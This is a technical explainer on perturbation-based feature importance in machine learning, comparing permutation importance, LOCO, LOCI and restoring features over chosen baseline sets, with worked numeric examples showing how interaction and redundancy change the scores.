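# Perturbation baselines in feature importance: how the choice of features to restore changes the score

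## What restoring a feature means, and two meanings of baseline

Feature importance measures how much each input of a machine learning model contributes to the quality of the model's predictions. Analysts compute it for random forests, neural networks and other models that are too complex to interpret directly. Some want to know what the model relies on, and others hope to learn about the process that produced the data. In one large family of methods, the analyst scrambles some inputs so that they carry no information about the quantity to predict, measures how much worse the predictions become, and then restores inputs to see how much of the lost accuracy returns. The best-known of these methods is permutation feature importance, which scrambles one input and leaves the rest intact. Leo Breiman introduced it for random forests in 2001.

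How much accuracy a model regains when a feature is restored depends on which other features have already been restored. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) treats this as the central difficulty of the field, because a feature contributes a different amount of information alone than when it is added to a larger set. An importance score is therefore incomplete unless the analyst specifies which features were already present.

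### The parts of a score

The calculation needs a fitted model, a loss function, and data on which the model did not train. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example, in which a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicts daily bicycle rentals from 12 features such as temperature, season and wind speed. The data set has 731 observations. A loss function turns each prediction and the true count into a penalty, such as the squared difference between them. The average penalty over days held out of training estimates the expected loss, or risk. The days are held out because a model can partly memorise its training rows, which makes its loss on those rows misleadingly low. The forest's root mean squared error on test data was 623 rentals, so its average squared loss was about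 388,000.

Perturbing a feature means replacing its values so that they no longer carry its information about the target. The analyst perturbs one or more features in the held-out rows, runs the same forest on the altered rows, and compares the new predictions with the same true counts. If the average loss rises, those features were helping the forest predict the counts. Restoring a feature means putting its true values back.

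Because the forest stays fixed, the result describes that forest. In *xplainfi*, a paper on a software package for such scores, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) distinguish this "model importance" from two other targets. Learner importance concerns the training procedure, and measuring it usually requires refitting the model on many samples of data. Importance in the data-generating process concerns the best possible predictor, which an analyst can only approximate. A feature with a real association can still have zero model importance if the forest failed to learn that association.

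### Variables and features

A second distinction is between a real-world quantity and the model input that carries it, which König, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021) call the "variable" and the "feature" in *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)*. The two normally have the same value, but an analyst can change the feature without changing the variable. In their example, a model predicts from zip code and job experience. It does not use ethnicity directly, but a person's ethnicity is associated with their zip code.

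Scrambling the zip-code feature changes only the model's input. People's addresses and the association between ethnicity and zip code in the population stay the same. Suppose that ethnicity is also an input, but the model ignores it. Scrambling ethnicity then changes no prediction, so its score is zero regardless of which other features are in place. Information about ethnicity still enters the model through zip code, but measuring that indirect influence requires a different kind of measure.

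Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, had drawn the same distinction for a causal reason. It is hard to establish whether zip code causes anything in society, but it is certain that a program's inputs cause its output, and this is the only causal knowledge they need to say what happens when somebody changes an input. In the literature on importance scores, a "feature" is simply a model input. The word has a looser sense in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, where, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes, it covers any meaningful piece of information that researchers can extract from a network's activations.

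### The value of a set, and the score over a baseline set

Let D be the set of all features and S any selection from it. Write x(S) for an input row in which the features in S have their true values and all the others have perturbed ones, and R(S) for the model's average loss on such rows. R(D) is then the loss on intact data, and R(∅), with the symbol for the empty set, is the loss when every feature is perturbed. The value of a set is the loss that restoring it saves:

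v(S) = R(∅) − R(S)

By this definition v(∅) is zero and v(D) is the total recovery. Now choose a baseline set B, the features already back in place, and a feature j outside it. The score of j over B is the further recovery that j brings:

v(B ∪ {j}) − v(B) = R(B) − R(B ∪ {j})

Covert and colleagues define v this way, starting from the loss of the model's mean prediction, and generally expect v to grow as S grows. But if a particular fitted model learned a false pattern from a feature, restoring that feature can raise the loss, which makes the score negative. Janzing and colleagues take the same difference for single predictions instead of average losses, and note that a contribution can be negative or exceed the value of the full set.

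The DEDACT paper states the idea for whole groups of features. Its Definition 1 takes two sets with no member in common, the features of interest K and the baseline features B, and defines the direct importance of K over B as

DI(K | B) = E[ L(f(x(B)), Y) ] − E[ L(f(x(B ∪ K)), Y) ]

where f is the model, Y the target, L the loss and E the average over the data. In words: perturb everything, restore B, and note the loss. Then restore K too and note the loss again. Direct importance is the amount by which it fell, which equals v(B ∪ K) − v(B). If B is empty, K returns to a fully perturbed input. If B holds every feature except one and K is that one, the formula gives permutation feature importance. König and colleagues also prove that a nonzero direct importance implies that the features in K causally affect the model's output, which is why the ignored ethnicity input could only score zero.

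Definition 1 requires the perturbed values to have the same joint distribution as the real features and to be independent of the real row and its target. An analyst can approximate this by picking another row at random as a donor for each test row and copying from it every value outside S, while keeping the test row's target. The copied values fit one another because they come from one donor, but they no longer fit the restored values. Restoring K makes its values match the target and the features in B again, but it also stops them from matching the copied values that remain. The fall in loss is the net result of both effects, so some of it can come from combinations of values that were absent from the model's training data.

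The definition also leaves open whether the analyst computes the loss of the original model's prediction for each perturbed row, or averages the predictions over many perturbed rows and computes the loss of that average. With squared loss and nothing restored, the single-row version starts from a loss that is higher by exactly the variance of the model's predictions, and the total recovery v(D) is larger by the same amount. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

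Scores along one order of restoring have a convenient property. Suppose an analyst restores features 1, 2 and so on up to d, and scores each over the ones that came before it. The sum is

[v({1}) − v(∅)] + [v({1, 2}) − v({1})] + … + [v(D) − v({1, …, d − 1})] = v(D)

Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel and the sum is v(D) − v(∅), which equals v(D) because v(∅) is zero. For example, if restoring three features one at a time lowers the average loss from 10 to 7, then to 4, then to 2, their scores are 3, 3 and 2, which add up to the total recovery of 8.

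Any other order must also add up to 8, but it may divide the 8 quite differently, so a correct total doesn't show that the division is fair. König and colleagues describe this problem for a decomposition of the same form, in which they add sources of information one by one to account for a single feature's score. A source early in the order gets credit for everything it shares with later ones, and whatever two sources achieve only jointly is credited to the later one. They consider this a major disadvantage because a source that shares its whole contribution with earlier ones appears irrelevant.

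### Two things with the name "baseline"

Anyone who computes such a score must choose which features to restore before the feature of interest and what to substitute for the features that stay unrestored. People call both of these the baseline, but they have different roles in the notation above. The baseline set B is an argument of v, so changing it leaves the function v the same. The stand-in value, or the distribution that supplies it, is part of the definition of v, so changing it alters the value of every set except the empty one and, as a rule, every score.

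*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that explain single predictions, uses different names for the two meanings. A "baseline" or "reference" is a point of comparison, such as an all-zeros input, the population mean, a sample from the training data or a blurred image. The set of features that count as present is a "coalition", a term from cooperative game theory. Other papers also usually use "coalition" for what the DEDACT paper calls the baseline set.

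Most writing on "baseline choice" is about the reference. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) covers how to choose the reference input for image classifiers, and the "baseline choice" part of the related-work section in *FRInGe* (2026) reviews ways to replace a single reference input with several or with a distribution. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) use "baseline" for the sample that supplies the values of absent features, and they warn that the choice heavily influences the result. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested 11 baselines, all of them ways to overwrite pixels: noise, a single value, a local average, or a partial removal of the image's frequencies. For the same image classifier, changing the baseline changed how explanation methods ranked on a common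 quality test.

Confusing the two meanings can mislead a reader about what an experiment established. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a method that is "robust to the baseline choice". On 500 ImageNet images, the method's quality score ranged only from 0.31 to 0.35 across a zero, a mean and a blurred reference image, while the older Integrated Gradients method scored from 0.16 to 0.30. This is useful evidence about the choice of reference, but it doesn't show whether a ranking of features would hold under a different baseline set.

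The bicycle data are an example of the reverse case, where the baseline set stays the same and the treatment of the missing feature changes. Ewald and colleagues scored each feature twice, once by shuffling its column and once by refitting the forest without it. Both procedures leave the other 11 features in place. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the record ranked in the top six both times, but in a different order.

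Burk and colleagues use "baseline" in a third sense. Their "featureless baseline" is the prediction a model makes with no features, which is the zero point of v.

### Two uses of "in isolation"

Features interact when they yield more together than the sum of what each yields alone. They are redundant when they yield less than that sum because they carry overlapping information. If v({1}) = a, v({2}) = b and v({1, 2}) = a + b + c, then c is positive when the two features interact and negative when they are redundant.

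König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, call c the cooperative impact and show that it is a net figure. A product term in the data can raise c while correlation between the features lowers it, and they construct a case in which the two effects cancel exactly, so a c of zero doesn't prove that two features work independently. c can also be positive without a product term. Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition*, build a target to which two correlated variables contribute only linearly. The variables still predict more together than separately, because one helps to remove what is irrelevant in the other.

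The DEDACT paper uses "in isolation" in two opposite senses, which give scores that differ by c. In the main text, König and colleagues say that a feature is restored in isolation when it alone returns to a fully perturbed input. The scores are then a and b, without any of c, because each feature is measured while its partner is still noise. In a footnote on cooperative games, however, they write that considering features only in isolation credits both with the interaction. That holds if the analyst starts from an intact input and perturbs only one feature. Losing either feature destroys the joint contribution, so the scores are a + c and b + c.

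Neither pair of scores adds up to the total recovery of a + b + c unless c is zero. Under interaction, the first pair falls short by c and the second overshoots by c. Under redundancy, the first pair's sum is too high because restoring one feature at a time counts the shared information twice, and the second pair's sum is too low because perturbing one at a time leaves that information out of both scores. According to the same footnote, the joint contribution goes to whichever feature the analyst perturbs first. This agrees with the rule for orders of restoring, since the first feature perturbed is the last one restored.

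The terms "restored alone" and "perturbed alone" avoid the ambiguity. Perturbing one feature of an intact input gives the same number as restoring that feature when all the others are intact, v(D) − v(D without j). "Restored alone" therefore refers to the smallest baseline set a feature can have, and "perturbed alone" to the largest.

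## Restoring a feature alone, over a chosen set, or over all the others

A baseline set can be empty, contain a few features that the analyst picks, or contain every feature except the one being scored. All three choices use the same model, held-out rows and subtraction, and they take about the same amount of compute. They can still rank the features in opposite orders, as two small models with three features each will show.

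### The steps for a fixed model

In the steps below, one "pass" means running the fitted model once over all the held-out rows, and d is the number of features.

To score each feature restored alone:

1. Pick a random donor row for every held-out row and replace all the feature values with the donor's. Run the model and record the average loss, R(∅).
2. Put the true values of feature j back, keep the donor's values everywhere else, and run the model again to get R({j}).
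3. Subtract. The score of j is R(∅) − R({j}).
4. Return j to the donor's values and repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next feature.

This takes d + 1 passes. Using the same donors in every pass helps, because both losses then contain the same sampling noise, and most of it cancels in the subtraction.

To score features over a chosen set B:

1. Leave the features in B at their true values and replace all the others with the donor's. Run the model to get R(B).
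2. Put feature j back as well and run the model to get R(B ∪ {j}).
3. Subtract. The score of j over B is R(B) − R(B ∪ {j}).

Scoring one feature takes two passes. Scoring every feature outside B takes 1 + d − |B| passes, where |B| is the number of features in B.

To score each feature over all the others:

1. Run the model on the intact rows to get R(D).
2. Shuffle the column of feature j, leave the other columns intact, and run the model to get R(D∖{j}), where D∖{j} means every feature except j.
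3. Subtract. The score of j is R(D∖{j}) − R(D).
4. Undo the shuffle and repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next feature.

This again takes d + 1 passes, and it is permutation feature importance (PFI). Writing out the two values shows why PFI equals the score over all the other features:

v(D) − v(D∖{j}) = [R(∅) − R(D)] − [R(∅) − R(D∖{j})] = R(D∖{j}) − R(D)

The loss of the fully perturbed input cancels out, so PFI can be computed without it. Shuffling a column also gives nearly the same result here as copying its values from randomly chosen rows, since each altered row takes only one value from another row.

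The draws are random, so Burk and colleagues advise repeating the perturbation and averaging the scores. With d features and m repeats, PFI needs 1 + d·m passes, because the intact run has no randomness and needs only one pass. Restoring features alone needs m·(d + 1) passes. For the 12 features of the bicycle data and ten repeats, PFI needs 121 passes and restoring features alone needs 130.

### An interaction

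Let Y = 3·X1 + 4·X2·X3, where the features are independent, each with mean zero and variance one. The model is this same formula, so it makes no error on intact rows and R(D) is 0. The loss is squared error, computed for each perturbed row without averaging predictions first. A tilde marks a donor's value. The calculations use the fact that the squared difference between two independent draws of a quantity is, on average, twice its variance.

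With nothing restored, the error is 3·(X1 − X̃1) + 4·(X2·X3 − X̃2·X̃3). The terms 3·X1 and 4·X2·X3 are uncorrelated and have variances 9 and 16, so the loss is 2·9 + 2·16 = 50, which is also the total recovery.

Restoring X1 alone removes the first part of the error, so the loss falls to 32 and X1 scores 18. Restoring X2 alone turns the second part into 4·X2·(X3 − X̃3), whose average square is still 16 × 1 × 2 = 32, so the loss stays at 50 and X2 scores 0. The true value of X2 does not reduce the loss as long as it is multiplied by a random number with mean zero. By symmetry, X3 also scores 0.

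When a feature is restored over all the others, its score is the loss from perturbing only that feature. Perturbing only X1 leaves the error 3·(X1 − X̃1) and a loss of 18. Perturbing only X2 leaves the error 4·X3·(X2 − X̃2) and a loss of 32, and perturbing only X3 also gives a loss of 32. X1 therefore ranks last, although it was the only feature with any importance when restored alone.

The zero scores depend on the features' means. If X3 had mean 1 instead of 0, with the same variance, the true value of X2 would be informative even when X3 is random, and X2 restored alone would score 32. Therefore, neither a low nor a high score for a feature restored alone shows that a formula has no product term.

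### A duplicate

Now let X2 be an exact copy of X1, and let X3 be independent of both. The model 2·x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 equals Y. Since X1 and X2 are always equal in real data, Y is also 4·X1 + 3·X3, with variance 16 + 9 = 25. Each donor supplies its values jointly, so its X1 and X2 are equal too, and the loss with nothing restored is again 50.

Restoring X1 alone leaves the error 2·(X2 − X̃2) + 3·(X3 − X̃3), which has a loss of 8 + 18 = 26, so X1 scores 24. X2 also scores 24. Restoring X3 alone leaves the error 4·(X1 − X̃1), which has a loss of 32, so X3 scores 18.

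Perturbing only X1 leaves the error 2·(X1 − X̃1) and a loss of 8. The same holds for X2, while perturbing only X3 gives a loss of 18. The scores for restoring each feature over all the others are therefore 8, 8 and 18, which moves X3 from last place to first.

The first copy restored recovers 24 and the second recovers 8 because the loss is squared. The pair is responsible for 32 of the 50. Restoring either copy halves the pair's error, which cuts its squared loss to a quarter, leaving 8 for the other copy to recover.

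The values of all eight possible sets give every score in both examples:

| Restored set S | Interaction: R(S) | Interaction: v(S) | Duplicate: R(S) | Duplicate: v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| {X1} | 32 | 18 | 26 | 24 |
| {X2} | 50 | 0 | 26 | 24 |
| {X3} | 50 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| {X1, X2} | 32 | 18 | 18 | 32 |
| {X1, X3} | 32 | 18 | 8 | 42 |
| {X2, X3} | 18 | 32 | 8 | 42 |
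| all three | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

### Why the scores do not add up to the total

Both models recover 50 in total. In the interaction example, the scores add up to 18 when each feature is restored alone and 82 when each is restored over all the others. In the duplicate example, the sums are 66 and 34.

Restoring the features one at a time in a single order gives scores that sum to 50. In the interaction example, the order X1, X2, X3 gives them 18, 0 and 32, while the order X1, X3, X2 gives the 32 to X2 and 0 to X3. PFI scores X2 and X3 as if each were restored last, so it counts the 32 twice. Restoring each feature alone scores it as if it were restored first, so neither X2 nor X3 gets the 32.

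In the example where X1 and X2 are duplicates, restoring the features in the order X1, X2, X3 gives contributions of 24, 8 and 18. Scoring each feature alone gives both duplicates 24, while permutation feature importance (PFI), which measures the effect of restoring a feature after all the others, gives both 8.

Covert and colleagues describe the same problem as one of approximation. They use a list of scores to predict v(S) by adding a constant to the scores of the features in S. Scores from restoring one feature alone are exact when S holds at most one feature. Scores from leaving out one feature are exact when S lacks at most one, provided that the constant is v(D) minus the sum of all the scores. Either list can be badly wrong at the opposite end of the range. For PFI in the interaction example, the constant is 50 − 82 = −32, so the prediction for the empty set is −32, although its true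 value is 0. In the duplicates example, the prediction for the empty set is 16.

The errors grow with the number of interacting features. If Y is the product of k independent features with mean zero, each feature scores zero when restored alone and gets credit for the full recovery when restored after all the others, so the PFI scores sum to k times the total recovery.

### LOCO and LOCI: the extremes by refitting

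Instead of feeding noise to a fixed model, an analyst can train a new model that never sees the missing features. Leave one covariate out (LOCO) works as follows:

1. Train the model on all the features and measure its loss on held-out rows.
2. Train it again, with the same learning procedure, on every feature except j, and measure the loss.
3. The score of j is the second loss minus the first.

Leave one covariate in (LOCI) takes the opposite extreme:

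1. Measure the loss of the best constant prediction, which for squared loss is the mean of the target.
2. Train a model on feature j only and measure its loss.
3. The score of j is the first loss minus the second.

LOCO needs d + 1 trained models to score all d features, and LOCI needs d models with one input each plus the constant. Training usually takes far more computation than a pass, so LOCO is slow when there are many features or the learner takes long to train. Burk and colleagues also recommend several refits when training is random. They consider LOCI rarely useful for single features because it measures only the association between one feature and the target, and statisticians have more suitable tools for that.

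With a perfect learner and squared loss, the value of a set becomes the variance of Y that the set can explain. The best model on X1 alone in the duplicate example predicts 4·X1 and explains 16 of the 25. The best model on X2 and X3 explains all 25, because the copy carries everything that X1 did. The table compares the two approaches:

| Feature | Restored alone | Over all others (PFI) | LOCI | LOCO |
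|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction: X1 | 18 | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Interaction: X2 and X3, each | 0 | 32 | 0 | 16 |
| Duplicate: X1 and X2, each | 24 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| Duplicate: X3 | 18 | 18 | 9 | 9 |

In the interaction example, the refitted scores are exactly half of the others. They differ only in scale, because the loss starts at 50, twice the variance of Y, when all features are perturbed, and at 25 when the prediction is constant. The scores for the duplicate features differ by more than scale. LOCO gives both copies zero, which Covert and colleagues cite as a defect of removing features one at a time, while PFI gives each copy 8 because the fixed model still uses both.

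The PFI scores of the two copies depend on how training happened to divide the weight between them. The models 3·x1 + 1·x2 + 3·x3 and 2·x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 make identical predictions on every real row. Under the first, X1 scores 30 when restored alone and 18 when restored over all the others, while X2 scores 14 and 2. LOCI remains 16 and LOCO remains 0 for both copies.

The weights can even have opposite signs. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, a linear model with product terms learned the expression 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2 for two nearly identical features that were unrelated to the target. The two terms cancel on intact rows. Under PFI they no longer cancel, and both features get a positive score, which makes them look useful. Restoring either feature alone, with predictions averaged over the missing features, also stops the terms from cancelling, but it gives a negative score, which makes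 the feature look harmful. This expression by itself raises the loss by about 0.26 under PFI and 0.13 when one feature is restored alone.

### First and last entry in regression

Statisticians faced the same choice in linear regression long before machine learning. They measure success by R², the share of the target's variance that the regression explains. Adding a predictor to an empty model raises R² by the predictor's squared correlation with the target, while adding it after all the others generally raises R² by a different amount. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, notes that Richard Darlington called this second increase the predictor's "usefulness" in 1968. The two increases are LOCI and LOCO for a linear model, except that LOCI and LOCO use held-out rows.

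For two predictors she gives both amounts in closed form. Let b1 and b2 be the regression coefficients after scaling each predictor to variance one, and let ρ be the correlation between the predictors. The variance that predictor 1 explains is then

- entered first: b1² + 2·b1·b2·ρ + b2²·ρ² = (b1 + b2·ρ)²
- entered last: b1²·(1 − ρ²)

A predictor's score includes all of the shared middle term and part of its partner's own contribution when the predictor enters first, but only what its partner cannot supply when it enters last.

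These formulas apply to an exam example in the *Disentangling* paper by König and colleagues. Students earn 4 points for doing their homework and 4 points for studying at least ten hours. Half of the students do the homework, half study that long, and 75 percent do both or neither, which gives a correlation of 0.5. The scaled coefficients are both 2. Out of a total variance of 12, each predictor explains (2 + 1)² = 9 when entered first and 4 × 0.75 = 3 when entered last, so its contribution to R² falls from 75 percent to 25 percent.

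Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, notes that both measures add up to R² if the predictors are uncorrelated, but generally not otherwise. Entering the predictors one after another gives shares that always add up to R², but she considers them unacceptable because they depend on the order of entry, except in the rare cases where the predictors have a natural order. By default, R's built-in function anova reports these order-dependent shares, while Anova in the package car reports each predictor's share on last entry. Ranking predictors by their t-values gives the same ranking as last entry.

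A plain linear regression has no product terms unless the analyst adds them, so any gap between a feature's scores at first and last entry comes from correlation rather than interaction. If the regression were fitted to the interaction example, X2 and X3 would score zero whether they entered first or last.

### Choosing the baseline set

The score depends more on which features are in the baseline set than on how many there are. In the interaction example, X2 scores 18 − 18 = 0 over {X1} and 32 − 0 = 32 over {X3}. In the duplicate example, X1 scores 32 − 24 = 8 over {X2} and 42 − 18 = 24 over {X3}. An analyst who picks B needs a reason for the choice, and two reasons are common.

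One reason to restore a feature over a chosen set is that some measurements already exist. Ewald and colleagues describe a doctor who has several biomarkers for a disease and wants to know whether a particular set of them can replace another one. The possible replacements then form the baseline set, B. Similarly, a clinic that already records every patient's age and blood pressure can put these two in B and score each candidate test over them. With five candidates this takes six passes, one for B alone and one for B with each test.

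The fixed model may be the wrong tool for that decision. It learned to use all its inputs, and the candidates outside B ∪ {j} still feed it noise. If the clinic would in practice use a model built only on the measurements it has, the better comparison is between two refitted models, which Ewald and colleagues write for a chosen set G as

E[ L(Y, f_G(X_G)) ] − E[ L(Y, f_{G ∪ {j}}(X_{G ∪ {j}})) ]

where f_G is a model trained on the features in G only. An empty G gives LOCI and a G with every feature except j gives LOCO. Relative feature importance, another method with a user-specified set, is easy to mistake for this score. It keeps all the other features intact and uses the set only to decide how to draw the replacement for j.

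The other reason to fix a set is that several features form one unit. A categorical variable often enters a model as several columns, and longitude and latitude only give a location together. The analyst then follows the steps above but perturbs and restores the members of a group together, with one pass per group. With refitting, the corresponding method is leave one group out (LOGO). Burk and colleagues find the opposite procedure, training on only one group, more useful than single-feature LOCI, for example when knowledge of the subject suggests the group. For linear regression, *Package {relaimpo}*, the manual of Grömping's R package, lists an argument "groups" for such groups and an argument "always" for predictors that stay in every model.

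Grouping removes the conflict in both examples. The product pair {X2, X3} scores 32 alone and 50 − 18 = 32 over X1, while X1 scores 18 both times. The copies {X1, X2} score 32 alone and 32 over X3, which scores 18 both times. The scores add up to 50 whether each group is restored alone or over the rest, because all the interaction and redundancy is inside the groups. However, grouping doesn't show how to divide the 32 between a pair's members.

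Restoring a group of features together can also reveal importance that neither extreme shows. Suppose ten exact copies share the weight of 4, each with a coefficient of 0.4, next to the same X3. Restoring one copy alone leaves 0.9² × 32 = 25.92 of the pair's former 32, so each copy scores 6.08. Each copy scores 0.32 when restored over all the others. X3 scores 18 at both extremes and ranks first, yet restoring the ten copies together recovers 32.

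### Splitting the gap into interaction and dependence

The gap between a feature's two extreme scores can come from interaction, dependence between the features, or both. The *Disentangling* paper separates these causes for squared loss. It defines v(S) as the variance that an optimal model explains with the features in S, so restoring a feature alone gives its LOCI score and restoring it over all the others gives its LOCO score.

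The starting point is the cooperative impact, which extends the quantity c from two single features to any two groups. For feature j and the set of all the others, which we can call the rest, it is v(D) − v({j}) − v(rest). Since LOCO is v(D) − v(rest), it follows that

LOCO of j = v({j}) + cooperative impact of j and the rest

The cooperative impact therefore equals the difference between a feature's score when restored alone and its score when restored over all the others. Computing v for more sets cannot show how much of that difference comes from interaction and how much from correlation. In an example from König and colleagues, Y = X1 + X2 + √6·X1·X2 with a correlation of 0.5 between the features, interaction and correlation cancel. Each feature alone then explains half the variance, just as in Y = X1 + X2 with independent features.

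Their solution is to fit one further kind of model, which may combine features freely within the rest but may only add the contribution of j to the contribution of the rest. Call the best such model g = g_j + g_rest, and let h be what the optimal model predicts beyond g. The remainder h is a "pure" interaction: knowing only j, or only the rest, its expected value is zero, so it contributes nothing to either side alone. They then prove that

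cooperative impact = Var(h) − [ Var(E[g_j | rest]) + Var(E[g_rest | j]) + 2·Cov(g_j, g_rest) ]

The first term, the interaction surplus, is never negative, so interaction can only raise LOCO above the score alone. The bracket measures dependence. Its two variances, the cross-predictability, measure how much of each side's contribution the other side could predict, and they can only lower the cooperative impact. The covariance can have either sign.

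In the interaction example, with X2 set against the rest, the best additive model is g = 3·X1, and h = 4·X2·X3 has variance 16. The features are independent, so the bracket is zero. X2 scores 0 alone and 0 + 16 = 16 under LOCO, and the whole gap is due to interaction. For X1 the gap is zero because the product X2·X3 lies entirely within the rest, so the additive model can represent it and it does not count as an interaction with X1.

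In the duplicate example, h is zero for X1 against the rest because the model is a sum. The cooperative impact is 25 − 16 − 25 = −16, all of it from dependence, and LOCO is 16 − 16 = 0. The further split of the bracket is not unique here, because the additive model can be written with a·X1 on one side and (4 − a)·X2 + 3·X3 on the other, for any number a. The cross-predictability is then a² + (4 − a)² and the covariance term is 2·a·(4 − a). Their sum is 16 for every a, but a = 2 divides it into 8 and 8, and a = 4 into 16 and 0. König and colleagues prove that the two sides are unique only under conditions such as a strictly positive density, which exact copies violate.

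The fixed-model scores for X1 also have a gap of −16, from 24 to 8, but this match is a coincidence caused by the equal weights. With weights of 3 and 1, the gap would be −12. The decomposition explains LOCI and LOCO but does not apply to PFI on a fixed model when features depend on each other.

Dependence can also make a feature score higher when it is restored over the others than when it is restored alone. In a variant of the exam example, homework is worth 4 points and attending a review session is worth 2, but students who did their homework tend to skip the session, with a correlation of −0.5. Attendance alone explains none of the variance, because its benefit exactly offsets the missing homework of those who attend. Added to homework, it explains 0.75 of the total variance of 3. There is no interaction, so the bracket is the covariance term of −2 plus the cross-predictability of 1.25,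 which equals −0.75. Subtracting it raises the score from 0 to 0.75.

In a third variant, the net figure hides an interaction. Students again do homework and study with a correlation of 0.5, but either activity is enough to earn 8 points and doing both earns nothing extra. Each feature still explains 9 alone. The interaction surplus is 3 and the dependence is 6, which leaves a cooperative impact of −3. An analyst who looked only at the drop from 9 for a feature restored alone to 6 for one restored after the other would see only redundancy.

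On real data the optimal model is unknown, so the method estimates each part from trained models on held-out rows. It needs three fits besides the full model, whatever the groups' size. König and colleagues applied it to 6,496 wines with ten chemical properties. Residual sugar had one of the two highest LOCO scores, but the score came from cooperation. Sugar makes wine denser, and sugar and density have opposite effects on the quality rating, so each masks the other's effect unless the model has both. Citric acidity was among the best predictors alone, but its LOCO score was near zero, mainly because volatile acidity carried similar information. In 20,433 Californian housing districts, most of the high LOCO scores for longitude and latitude came from interactions. These results depend on how well one type of model, the explainable boosting machine, captured the data, since an interaction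 that the model missed cannot appear in the surplus.

The decomposition compares only a feature's score alone with its score over all the others, and a feature can score zero on both yet still be valuable when restored over some of the others. Let Y = 4·X2·X3, with independent features as before, and add an exact copy of X2. With refitting, X2 scores 0 alone, because it lacks X3, and 0 over all the others, because the copy replaces it. Over {X3} it scores 16, the entire variance of Y. The cooperative impact, the interaction surplus and the dependence are all zero, since the product of X3 and the copy can be computed from the other features.

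Another kind of decomposition finds such cases by searching the baseline sets. Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues split a feature's largest possible LOCO score into unique, redundant and synergistic parts, and *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) gives the split explicitly. The unique part is the feature's lowest score across all baseline sets. The redundant part is its score on its own minus its lowest score, and the synergistic part is its highest score minus its score on its own. For X2 in the case just described, the three parts are 0, 0 and 16. For X1 in the duplicate example, the refitted scores give 0, 16 and 0. According to *Cooperative effects in feature importance of individual patterns* (2025), the sets that produce the lowest and highest scores also identify the feature's redundant and synergistic partners. With d features, an exhaustive search must try 2^(d−1)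 baseline sets per feature, or 2,048 for each of the 12 features in the bicycle data.

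## What stands in for the features that are not restored

The worked examples so far filled every unrestored feature with the value from a random donor row. Analysts also use fixed values, shuffle each column separately, draw values conditioned on the restored features, or refit the model. Each rule defines a different function v, so a feature's score can change even when the model and baseline set stay the same. In the example where X2 duplicates X1, changing the rule can move X1's score from above X3's to below it.

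### Fixed values

The simplest rule sets each unrestored feature to one number, such as zero or the feature's mean. For images, the usual choices are black or grey pixels or a blurred copy of the picture. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks similarly replace an internal activation with zero or its mean. This rule takes the least computation because each set of restored features needs only one pass through the model and no random draws.

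The drawback of replacing features with a fixed number, such as zero, is that the number has its own meaning in the data. Chen and colleagues show this with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. If the data code men as 0, a man's gender contributes nothing to his prediction relative to an all-zeros reference. If the data code men as 1 and the model changes to match, his gender contributes −10, although the prediction is the same. In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and the reference value. This is true whichever other features the analyst has restored, so no choice of baseline set removes the discrepancy. Using the mean as the reference removes it, but the mean gender is half male and half female, a value that no row contains.

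A fixed value also hides any feature that equals it. Restoring a black pixel to a black reference image changes nothing, so the pixel scores zero even if the model relies on its being black.

All the features in the duplicate example have mean zero. If the analyst fills in this mean, the fully replaced input gives a prediction of 0 and a loss of 25. X1 scores 12 when restored alone, and X3 scores 9. If the analyst instead fills in 1, which is one standard deviation above the mean, the fully replaced input gives a prediction of 7 and a loss of 25 + 49 = 74. Restoring X1 alone lowers the loss to 38 and restoring X3 alone lowers it to 32, so X1 scores 36 and X3 scores 42. X3 now ranks first because part of each score comes from undoing an error that the reference value introduced.

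### Joint draws and separate shuffles

Drawing replacement values from the data avoids singling out one value. The earlier calculations use joint draws, in which all the replaced values in a row come from the same donor row. Many programmers would find it more natural to shuffle each unrestored column separately. Chen and colleagues call this the "product of marginals" approach, and also describe a cruder version that draws each value uniformly from the feature's range. Both take one pass per draw, as joint draws do.

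Separate shuffles break the relationships among the unrestored features. In the duplicate example, the two copies no longer agree with each other, and the error with nothing restored is

4·X1 − 2·X̃1 − 2·X̃2 + 3·(X3 − X̃3)

where X̃1 and X̃2 are now independent. The loss is 16 + 4 + 4 + 18 = 42. With a joint donor it was 50, because both copies then pushed the prediction in the same direction. Restoring X1 alone leaves a loss of 26 under either rule, since only one copy is still perturbed. The score of X1 therefore falls from 24 to 16, below the 18 of X3.

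When all the other features are restored, the scores stay at 8, 8 and 18, because the two rules are identical if only one column is perturbed. The choice of rule matters most for small baseline sets, which leave many features unrestored.

### Averaging the predictions

With random draws, the analyst can compute the loss for each perturbed row, as in the examples so far, or average the model's predictions over many draws first. The averaged prediction for a set S is

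f_S(x_S) = E[ f(x_S, X̃) ]

where x_S holds the true values of the features in S and X̃ supplies the rest. With squared loss, the gap described earlier for the empty set exists for every set:

loss per row = loss of the averaged prediction + E[ Var( f(x_S, X̃) | x_S ) ]

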